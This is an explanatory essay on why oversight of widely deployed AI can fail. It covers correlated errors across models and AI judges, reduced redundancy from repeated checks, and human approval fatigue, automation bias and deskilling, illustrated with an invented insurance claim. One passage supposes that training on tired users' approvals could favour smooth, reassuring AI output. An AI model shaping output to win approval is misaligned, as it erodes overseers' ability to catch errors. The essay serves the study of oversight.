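# Oversight failure in widely deployed AI: shared errors and the loss of human checking skill

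## What oversight means and how it can fail

AI oversight means having people or tools detect and correct the errors of an AI system in use. Insurers, hospitals, banks and software firms now hand a good deal of drafting, sorting and deciding to AI models, mostly large language models (programs that generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing). These organizations know that the models make mistakes, so they add checks. A clerk approves a letter before it goes out, a radiologist looks at a scan again, or a second model reviews what the first one wrote. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

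Human oversight can be formally in place and still catch no errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore define it as monitoring a system and intervening when something needs correcting, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) likewise calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes.

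Oversight might fail in many places at once. If many organisations run the same model, or very similar ones, the same mistake can appear in all of them. If their checkers have grown inattentive or out of practice, they can all miss it. This can happen even if no AI system hides anything and no attacker breaks in.

### The parts of a checking arrangement

In an invented insurance claim, a householder asks for £6,000 for a kitchen floor ruined by water. The policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. The file includes a plumber's note that the joint had been dripping for months. A language model processes the file and wrongly drafts a decision to pay in full, attributing the damage to a burst pipe.

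Oversight of that draft involves four things: the AI that produced it, the checker (the person or tool that judges whether the output is correct), the evidence each checker can see, and the power to stop or change the payment. This insurer has two checkers in a row, first an AI judge (a language model that reviews another model's output) and then a human claims handler.

The AI judge checks the draft first. If it is the same model that wrote the draft, or a closely related one, it may make the same mistake about the plumber's note and pass the draft. The handler then sees a recommendation, a four-line summary and an "approve" button. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three requirements: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to interpret it correctly. Oversight can fail at each of these. If the summary, written by the model that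 made the mistake, leaves out the note and the screen doesn't show it elsewhere, even a handler with twenty years' experience could not find the error there. If the note is on page eleven, a handler with ninety claims to close may never get that far. A handler who does read it may take the dripping for an after-effect of the burst.

Intervention has its own conditions, adapted from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). The overseer needs authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible. A handler who spots the leak at half past eleven can't stop the payment if it leaves automatically at noon and there is no way to hold it.

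People other than the handler can also catch errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. An analyst at the insurer might notice payouts for water damage rising even if no handler had objected to any of them. Customers may also report errors, depending on whom the error hurts. If the model had wrongly refused the claim, the householder would probably have complained, but hardly anyone complains about being paid £6,000 they weren't owed. The formal check therefore matters more when an error favours the customer.

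### Measuring a checker

We can measure a checker's performance with two rates. The miss rate is the share of errors that the checker lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags. The hit rate, the share of errors caught, is one minus the miss rate. For example, if the handler catches 50 percent of wrong drafts and flags 5 percent of correct ones, the miss rate is 50 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent.

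Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to exactly this kind of work, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. Five percent lies below −1.645, so z(0.05) = −1.645. The handler's sensitivity is therefore 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

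We can imagine that every draft gives the handler some impression of wrongness, strong or faint. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for correct drafts and another, centred higher, for faulty drafts. The distance between their centres is d′. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide, and the handler flags correct and faulty drafts at the same rate.

The handler's threshold is how wrong a draft must seem before the handler flags it, and it can change while sensitivity (d′) stays the same. The table assumes 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, and a handler whose d′ is 1.645 throughout.

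| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Wrong drafts caught (of 20) | Correct drafts flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rarely | 1% | 25% | 5 | 10 |
| As in the example | 5% | 50% | 10 | 49 |
| Flags readily | 20% | 79% | 16 | 196 |

At the 5 percent setting, the handler raises 59 flags, and 49 of them are false alarms. A manager who is tired of delayed payments will want fewer flags. The handler can drift to the 1 percent setting in response, which loses half the catches without any change in skill. Judging the handler by plain accuracy makes the problem worse, because the handler judges 941 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, while somebody who approves every draft unread judges 980 correctly.

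A checker's threshold can also shift toward rejecting too much. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as judges of whether restaurant recommendations met a customer's requirements, in 19 tasks and 4,551 judgments. The study varied the accompanying description of the work behind each recommendation. With no description, the judges rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations. With a long description that claimed careful verification, they rejected 60 percent, and accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent. In both conditions they caught nearly every seeded error (a known mistake planted to test the checker), and d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, so they had become more inclined to reject but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. These figures come from trials in which the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Adding the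 name cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds.

This evidence is limited because three of the five models account for most of the shift. The review that exposed each error was also always in view, so the experiment cannot show how these models cope with a well-hidden mistake. Still, it separates two problems that need different fixes. Low sensitivity calls for a better checker or better evidence, while a badly placed threshold calls for new instructions or a decision about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. On Chen and colleagues' figures, the long descriptions would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) draws the same distinction for people who use AI decision aids, whose overall results can be similar even when their thresholds differ.

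### The argument in five premises

The case for widespread, uncaught error rests on five claims, and different evidence would weaken each of them.

1. Many organisations rely on the same model or on similar ones, a condition known as monoculture. Usage data would weaken this claim if they showed organisations spread across unrelated models, or if local documents and rules turned out to make one model behave quite differently from firm to firm.
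2. Those models err on the same cases. Their errors are correlated, which means that they coincide more often than they would if each system erred independently. Tests of several models on the same real cases would count against this if joint failures proved about as rare as independence predicts.
3. AI judges share the errors of the models they review. This claim would suffer if judges caught mistakes from their own model family as readily as mistakes from an unrelated one.
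4. People overlook rare errors in work that is usually right. The most telling counter-evidence would be seeded errors, planted at realistically low rates in ordinary work, that staff kept finding month after month.
5. People lose the skill to find the errors. Against this would stand long-time users of AI whose unaided performance (how well they do the task with the AI absent) held up, unlike that of the doctors in one colonoscopy study, who found fewer growths unaided after a period of working with AI.

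If all five hold, errors can be widespread and uncaught at the same time.

A mistake spreads further when firms share models and errors, and it lasts longer when checking is weak. This can happen even if every firm acts sensibly, since a formal result shows that each firm can gain by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm while the firms collectively make worse decisions. The conclusion also doesn't require every claim to hold at full strength, because even skilled handlers would miss many errors if they were distracted. The argument's weakest point seems to be an assumption missing from the list, that insurers learn of each other's discoveries late or not at all. If the news is passed on, one alert checker at one insurer can expose a mistake that every other insurer has missed.

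### Where the argument comes from

Bainbridge (1983) raised the worry about lost skill in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching the controls may take over as a beginner and make the process swing around its target. Knowledge also fades, because people readily recall only what they use often. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were run by former manual operators, whose successors could not be expected to have the same skills.

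Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on scattered studies, and many of its examples give the operator seconds or minutes to act. A claims handler generally has longer. Bainbridge closed by saying that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which is a good reason to be careful when applying her conclusions about control rooms to office work. Two of her points still apply well because they have little to do with speed. Unused knowledge is hard to retrieve, and people do not closely monitor automation that has worked acceptably for a long time.

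The worry about shared dependence comes from computer security. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft Windows had 94 percent of the American market for consumer client software in 2002, so nearly all personal computers had the same weaknesses. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because the next machine they reached was very likely to be similar. Geer and colleagues also distinguished random breakdowns from shared flaws, which matters a great deal for AI judges. A spare machine protects against a random breakdown, but only a different kind of machine protects against a flaw that the spare would share.

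Their publisher, a trade association, had argued against Microsoft's monopoly during antitrust proceedings. The document was therefore partly advocacy, but its point about spares still holds. The analogy with AI is imperfect, though, because somebody writes a worm and it then spreads from machine to machine, while an ordinary model error is in every copy of the model from the start. The error appears whenever a firm encounters the kind of case that triggers it.

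In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) address the human side of oversight failure, arguing that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. The person who uses an agent also supervises it and must repeatedly grant permission. The steps come faster than anyone can examine them, so approving becomes a reflex, which they call approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to flag, adds to the problem. Over time the user loses track of what the agent is doing, and later loses practice in the work itself.

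Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that the plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour smooth and reassuring output, which can lead users to check even less. Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurement of this loop in operation.

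Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the reader to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for habits to catch up. The contrast with search engines is persuasive. Their evidence of present harm is weaker, because some of it comes from users' reports of boredom and from brain recordings made during AI-assisted essay writing, neither of which measures missed errors. They concede a good deal to those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but point out that an explanation is of little use to someone too tired or unpractised to examine it. They also doubt that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, because that depends on advances nobody has demonstrated.

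The position paper covers a person and the agents that person supervises. It explains how a claims handler at one insurer might come to approve the £6,000 payment. Explaining how fifty insurers could make the same wrong payment also requires accounting for the errors their systems share.

### Three handlers, one wrong approval

The insurer's records show only that a handler approved the payment. Quite different conditions can lie behind that entry.

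The handler may know household claims thoroughly but not have followed this one, because an agent corresponded with the plumber for three weeks and the handler arrived only at the last step. Spending time with the file closes that gap. Bainbridge described the same gap in control rooms, where operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

The handler may instead have read the plumber's note and approved the claim because the system is nearly always right, even though they would have refused the same claim had it arrived without a recommendation. This is automation bias, and extra time alone may do little to reduce it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's.

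The handler may also have lost the ability to tell a slow leak from a burst pipe after years of approving drafts. This is deskilling, the decline of a skill through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing any, and raises the question of when the lawyer loses the feel for a strategic omission. Only practice at the work itself will help with deskilling.

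Low sensitivity on ordinary work would not reveal which condition is present, since a handler who lacks the background, one who has stopped weighing the evidence and one who can no longer interpret it may all struggle to separate good drafts from bad. A small test with seeded errors could. The insurer would give each handler two comparable claims, both with the full file and enough time, one with no AI recommendation and one with a wrong recommendation. If each handler had only one of the conditions, the results should look like this:

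| Condition | No recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Has not followed the case | Decides correctly | Catches the error |
| Defers to the tool | Decides correctly | Approves the error |
| Has lost the skill | Decides wrongly | Approves the error |

Real claims handlers will show a mixture of these conditions, and one can turn into another. Someone who always defers to the AI gets no practice at deciding, and after enough years their independent judgment will not be worth much. When the AI service goes down, handlers who have been deferring to it can go back to settling claims by hand only if they still have the skill.

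## Why coinciding errors defeat repeated checks

The insurer in the earlier example checks each draft twice, first with an AI judge and then with a claims handler. Suppose each misses 5 percent of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, the handler misses 5 percent of the wrong drafts that the judge missed, so 0.25 percent of all wrong drafts get past both. If they tend to miss the same drafts, that figure can be ten times as high.

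How much higher depends on the correlation between their misses, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). Score each wrong draft 1 for a checker that misses it and 0 for a checker that catches it. A checker's average score is then its miss rate, p. If we multiply the two checkers' scores for a draft, the product is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the scores is the average product minus the product of the averages, which here means the joint miss rate minus p². Dividing the covariance by the variance of the scores, which is p(1 − p) for scores of 0 and 1, gives the correlation. Rearranged, that becomes:

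joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two checks each miss 5 percent of wrong drafts (p = 0.05) and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5). The probability that both miss the same wrong draft is 0.0025 + 0.02375, or about 2.6 percent. About 263 of every 10,000 wrong drafts therefore get through, compared with 25 if the errors were independent.

The insurer could not see this from the handler's results alone. In a test on a mixed batch of errors, the handler would still catch 95 percent. But the handler catches only 47.5 percent of the errors the judge has missed, and the second check matters only for those errors.

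### Some cases are harder than others

Two checkers can miss the same cases even if they share no model, manager or textbook. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

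Eckhardt and Lee gave every input a number θ (theta), the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. For checkers, θ is case difficulty, the chance that a typical checker gets the case wrong. If we pick two checkers at random and they work apart, both fail on a given case with probability θ². The joint miss rate over all cases is the average of θ², and since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average,

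joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They gave the example of two similar coins that land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If somebody chooses the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25. The coins don't influence each other, but a tail on one is a hint that the second condition holds, just as one checker's miss is a hint that the case is hard.

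The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that checkers miss 1 percent of easy errors and 41 percent of hard ones, and that one error in ten is hard. Out of 10,000 errors, we would expect:

| Kind of error | Number | Missed by one checker | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 90 | 1 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 410 | 168 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 169 |

Each checker misses 5 percent of cases overall, as before. Because the miss rate varies between cases, the two checkers' misses have a correlation of about 0.3, and both checkers miss 1.7 percent of cases, nearly seven times the 0.25 percent that independence predicts. Almost every joint miss is a hard case, so training that eliminated all misses on easy cases would lower each checker's miss rate from 5 to 4.1 percent but leave the joint rate at 1.7 percent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant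 Software* examines a similar trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

Adding checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If any one of three checkers can stop an error, the joint miss rate in this example falls to 0.69 percent, compared with 0.0125 percent under independence. Majority voting also requires more programs when failures coincide. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, the average program failed on about one input in 5,000, and at most a tenth of programmers got any given input wrong. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five under independence. If more than half of programmers get an input wrong, each extra program makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

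The variance formula assumes that the checkers work separately. A handler who can see that the AI judge approved a draft may be swayed by that approval, which would increase the correlation. If the second checker is an exact copy of the first and always gives the same answer to the same case, it catches no errors that the first one missed. Each case then has a difficulty of either 0 or 1, ρ is 1, and the joint miss rate stays at 5 percent.

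### Deliberately different checkers

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each program to come from a different pool, with its own methods and therefore its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

joint miss rate = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

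A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose the handler struggles with errors whose evidence lies deep in the file, and the insurer adds a program that compares repair dates with policy dates. Each misses 41 percent of the tenth of errors that are hardest for it and 1 percent of the rest. If the two hard tenths don't overlap, 0.09 percent of errors get past both checkers. If they overlap by half, 0.89 percent do. That is about half the rate for two checkers with the same hard tenth, but more than three times the rate if their misses were independent.

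Few organisations could be confident of getting the best case. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They still expected a pair of programs built by different methods to be more reliable than a pair built by similar methods, if the individual programs are equally reliable. If they aren't, a good program paired with a very different but much weaker one can be less reliable than two good programs of the same kind. An insurer that replaced a strong AI judge with a poor one from another company, just for variety, could make the same mistake.

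Anyone relying on repeated checks therefore has to measure how often the checkers miss the same errors. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that failures are independent, and that independence should not simply be assumed. Office checks fail often enough to make the overlap easier to measure. If the insurer planted 1,000 errors like those in the table, it would expect both checkers to miss two or three of them if their misses were independent, and about 17 if both found the same cases hard.

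### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set could have filtered out faults that several programs shared.

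They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Had the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases of joint failure.

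Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Students at both universities had made the shared mistakes, so being taught together doesn't explain them.

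Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections. The critics called the programmers' methods casual, the task small and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and they conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which programmers fixed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

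Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote fails when programs go wrong on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. Identical faults can also rarely cause joint failures. The cosine mistake was in four programs but made more than one of them fail together on only eight cases. They added that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. According to Knight and Leveson, a group that included one of their critics tested the 20 programs from a later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and rejected independence there too.

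Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on independence. The critics' doubts about scale are more reasonable, because student programs of a few hundred lines are much smaller than a flight control system, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other applications.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority votes among three programs failed on average 0.004 percent of the time, against 0.07 percent for single programs. They said explicitly that the experiment did not prove that redundancy doesn't work. Littlewood and colleagues regard the averages as quite a positive result, but warn that some trios did considerably worse than some single programs. An organisation that buys one particular arrangement therefore can't count on getting the average result.

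Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 programs on a million cases and found 429 joint failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These averages overstate the benefit of voting a little, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of single-program failures, and voting is good at eliminating a lone outlier. The worst trios still failed on 419 cases. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found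 that voting among programs written by language models achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would allow.

### The effective number of checkers

A manager with ten correlated checkers may want to know how many independent ones they are worth. A common approximation comes from the variance of an average. If N checkers each give a score with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average score is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For n independent checkers it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

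effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten checkers at ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Hiring more of the same hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation (ρ) | 2 checkers | 10 checkers | 100 checkers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
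| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is exact for averages, such as a pooled score from several AI judges, but it is only a rough guide to how often all the checkers miss the same error. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, and two hypothetical insurers show why. Each has ten checkers, every checker misses 5 percent of errors, and every pair of checkers has a correlation of 0.5. At the first insurer, 9.5 percent of errors are tricky, and each checker misses about half of those and catches the rest. All ten miss the same error about 0.015 percent of the time. At the second insurer, 2.6 percent of errors are invisible to every checker, perhaps because the evidence isn't in the file, and each checker misses 2.5 percent of the rest at random. All ten miss the same error 2.6 percent of the time, about 170 times the first insurer's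 rate. Both insurers have an effective number of 1.8, but an eleventh checker would nearly halve the joint misses at the first and do nothing at the second.

### From checkers to organisations

Correlation has a different effect when we count failures across organisations, because there it can leave the average unchanged. Take 100 organisations, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a serious failure in its AI system. The expected number of failures is one a year, whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly k in a year is

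C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k organisations from 100. Adding this up from k = 10 gives a chance of about one in 13 million that ten or more fail in the same year. If all the risk comes from one shared cause, either nobody fails or all 100 do, and the chance that all 100 fail is 1 percent.

| In one year | Independent causes | One shared cause |
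|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

Real organisations fall somewhere between these columns, but even a small shared risk greatly raises the chance of many failures. If only a tenth of each organisation's risk came from the shared cause, the chance of ten or more failures would be about one in 1,000, roughly 13,000 times the figure for independent failures. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because with one shared cause there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without a failure.

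Whether the spread matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If one hospital's system goes down, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but not if every hospital in the region is down. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so ten together are a hundred times as bad as one. Expected harm is then about 50 times as high with the shared cause as with independent ones.

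Limited repair capacity has a similar effect. If specialists can restore only five organisations a year, the shared cause leaves an average of 0.95 organisations a year waiting for help, because once a century it leaves 95 waiting at once. With independent causes the average is 0.0006. Littlewood and colleagues make a related point about single safety systems, where an engineer has to promise that the failure rate will stay below some limit. In their hypothetical example, a second program only halves the average failure rate, but the limit the engineer can promise with 99 percent confidence becomes ten times lower.

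For other kinds of harm, it makes little difference how the failures are spread over time. If each failure costs an insurer a fixed sum, nobody goes bankrupt and no repair is delayed by a backlog, then 100 failures in one year cost the same as one a year for a century. A shared cause may even make failures easier to deal with, since 100 identical failures are hard to overlook and one correction to the model may fix them all. But someone has to recognise the failures, and a wrong payment that no customer complains about could go unnoticed at all 100 insurers.

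A single organisation has little reason to worry about coinciding errors, because its own risk is 1 percent a year in both columns of the table. Coinciding errors matter more to those who depend on many of the organisations at once, such as patients who need another hospital when their own fails, or reinsurers who cover a hundred insurers' losses.

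## How often different AI models make the same mistake

A second AI model gives an insurer less protection the more strongly its errors are correlated with the first model's. Researchers can measure this correlation fairly easily, because public leaderboards (websites that rank models on a common test) often keep each model's answer to each question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models this way in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, and later researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the results.

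### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The researchers also built their own test, in which 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. They rated 450 of those pairs by hand.

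Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Agreement expected from random choice | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% |
| HELM | 33% | 60% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, and so did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. In the résumé test, the researchers subtracted their own rating from each model's rating. For a typical pair of models, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because any mistake in the researchers' rating shifted both models' differences in the same direction.

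Kim and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same architecture (the basic design of the network) added 7.6. On HELM, which includes the big companies' commercial models, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy made a much bigger difference there, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. A separate group led by Shashwat Goel also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for an organisation that buys the best model from each of two companies in the hope that they will fail on different cases.

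### Grading and hiring with similar models

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a grader, which marked another model's answer as correct if it matched its own. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it passed the wrong answers it shared with them. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. Graders often inflated the accuracy of models from their own company the most. A real AI judge can usually do more than compare answers, since it can read the claim file, but it has the same problem if it misreads the file the same way the other model did.

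The other application was a simulated job market in which each firm used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, an applicant would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being rejected by all of them (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a model picked at random from the researchers' set, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If all 20 firms had used the same model in the same way, the figure would have been 75 percent, because every firm would have picked the same quarter.

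Using different models therefore greatly reduced the number of applicants rejected by every employer, but that number was still far higher than it would be if the models chose independently. Kim and colleagues point out that some of these rejections may be justified, because a few résumés may be a poor fit for any employer.

The results changed when Kim and colleagues simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms that could each hire only one person. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because a favoured applicant had offers from every firm and could choose. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the people whom human raters had scored highest. Among the markets that used AI rankings, firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than models picked at random,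 but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are more tempting than others. If three quarters of the wrong answers to each four-option question went to one tempting option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, two models that erred independently would choose the same wrong answer 59 percent of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the HELM figure.

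Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how far this kind of explanation goes. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used item response theory, a method from psychology for analysing exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and it estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version they used,

chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

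θ is the test-taker's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the proportion of the area under the curve to its left, so it is the inverse of z in the formula for d′.

The formula has to include question difficulty because even models with nothing else in common tend to fail on the same hard questions, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs.

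Jo and colleagues scored each model's response as 1 if correct and 0 if not, then subtracted the predicted chance of a correct response. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as a difficult item. If the remainders for two models tend to rise and fall together, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain. The models on both leaderboards looked strongly correlated when the researchers left out difficulty, as in the earlier research. Accounting for difficulty shrank the correlations considerably and made some slightly negative.

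The difficulty scores come from the same models whose similarity is in question, so the method can miss errors they share, and its result is not a refutation. If every model on a leaderboard has the same blind spot about slow leaks, all of them will fail the questions on that topic. The method will then label those questions hard, and difficulty will appear to explain all the agreement between the models.

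Models that make similar errors can seem to err independently when they are compared only with each other. In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple prediction models to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which all combine the outputs of many decision trees, so they should make similar errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed the forests alone, the forests seemed to err independently. The similarity appeared as the researchers added other kinds of model, because some of the "hard" cases turned out to be hard only for forests. The errors of OpenAI's models on HELM also looked unrelated until the researchers added models from other companies.

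Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand what to count as ordinary difficulty, because they cannot determine it from the data.

For HELM, Jo and colleagues concluded that the data cannot show whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the test hides their similarity. They were more definite about Hugging Face, which has a wider range of models. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters tended to match who had built the models and from what, not strengths in particular subjects. The researchers took this as evidence of some real excess similarity.

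In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one very small model. After correcting for guessing, Ali found only a marginal excess correlation between questions, which came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. This favours the sceptics, but correlations between questions reflect only differences among the models, so Ali's method would miss a flaw that all 24 shared.

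*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, the study used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. After allowing for this, the two models still chose the same wrong answer more often than expected, by about 14 percent of the greatest possible excess. Hard questions may account for some of that excess, because the calculation uses each model's overall error rate and doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each question.

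Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to spot models that fail differently. They gave the models open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' replies became when compressed together, which indicates how many patterns of wording the replies share. Pairs whose replies had the least in common showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs whose replies had the most in common. The method needs no answer key, so it would suit an organisation with plenty of AI output but few cases with known answers. However, the relationship is fairly weak, and a buyer could not rely on it to judge a single pair of models.

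### What the explanation changes

An insurer that wrongly pays £6,000 for a slow leak loses the same amount whether its two models both missed the error because the case was hard or because they share a flaw. The overall rate of joint misses is therefore the right figure for estimating losses, even if the cause of those misses is disputed.

The right fix for the insurer depends on why the models made the same mistake. If one company's models misread the phrase "dripping for months", a model from another company may catch the error. If the plumber's note is illegible, changing supplier won't help, and the insurer needs to phone the plumber. Every language model on the market might also misread a note that an experienced handler would understand at once. Under item response theory, that note would count as hard because all the models fail on it, though it is hard only for models. The insurer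 should then keep a person on the job, and should worry if that person is losing the skill.

### Forecasts and prediction markets

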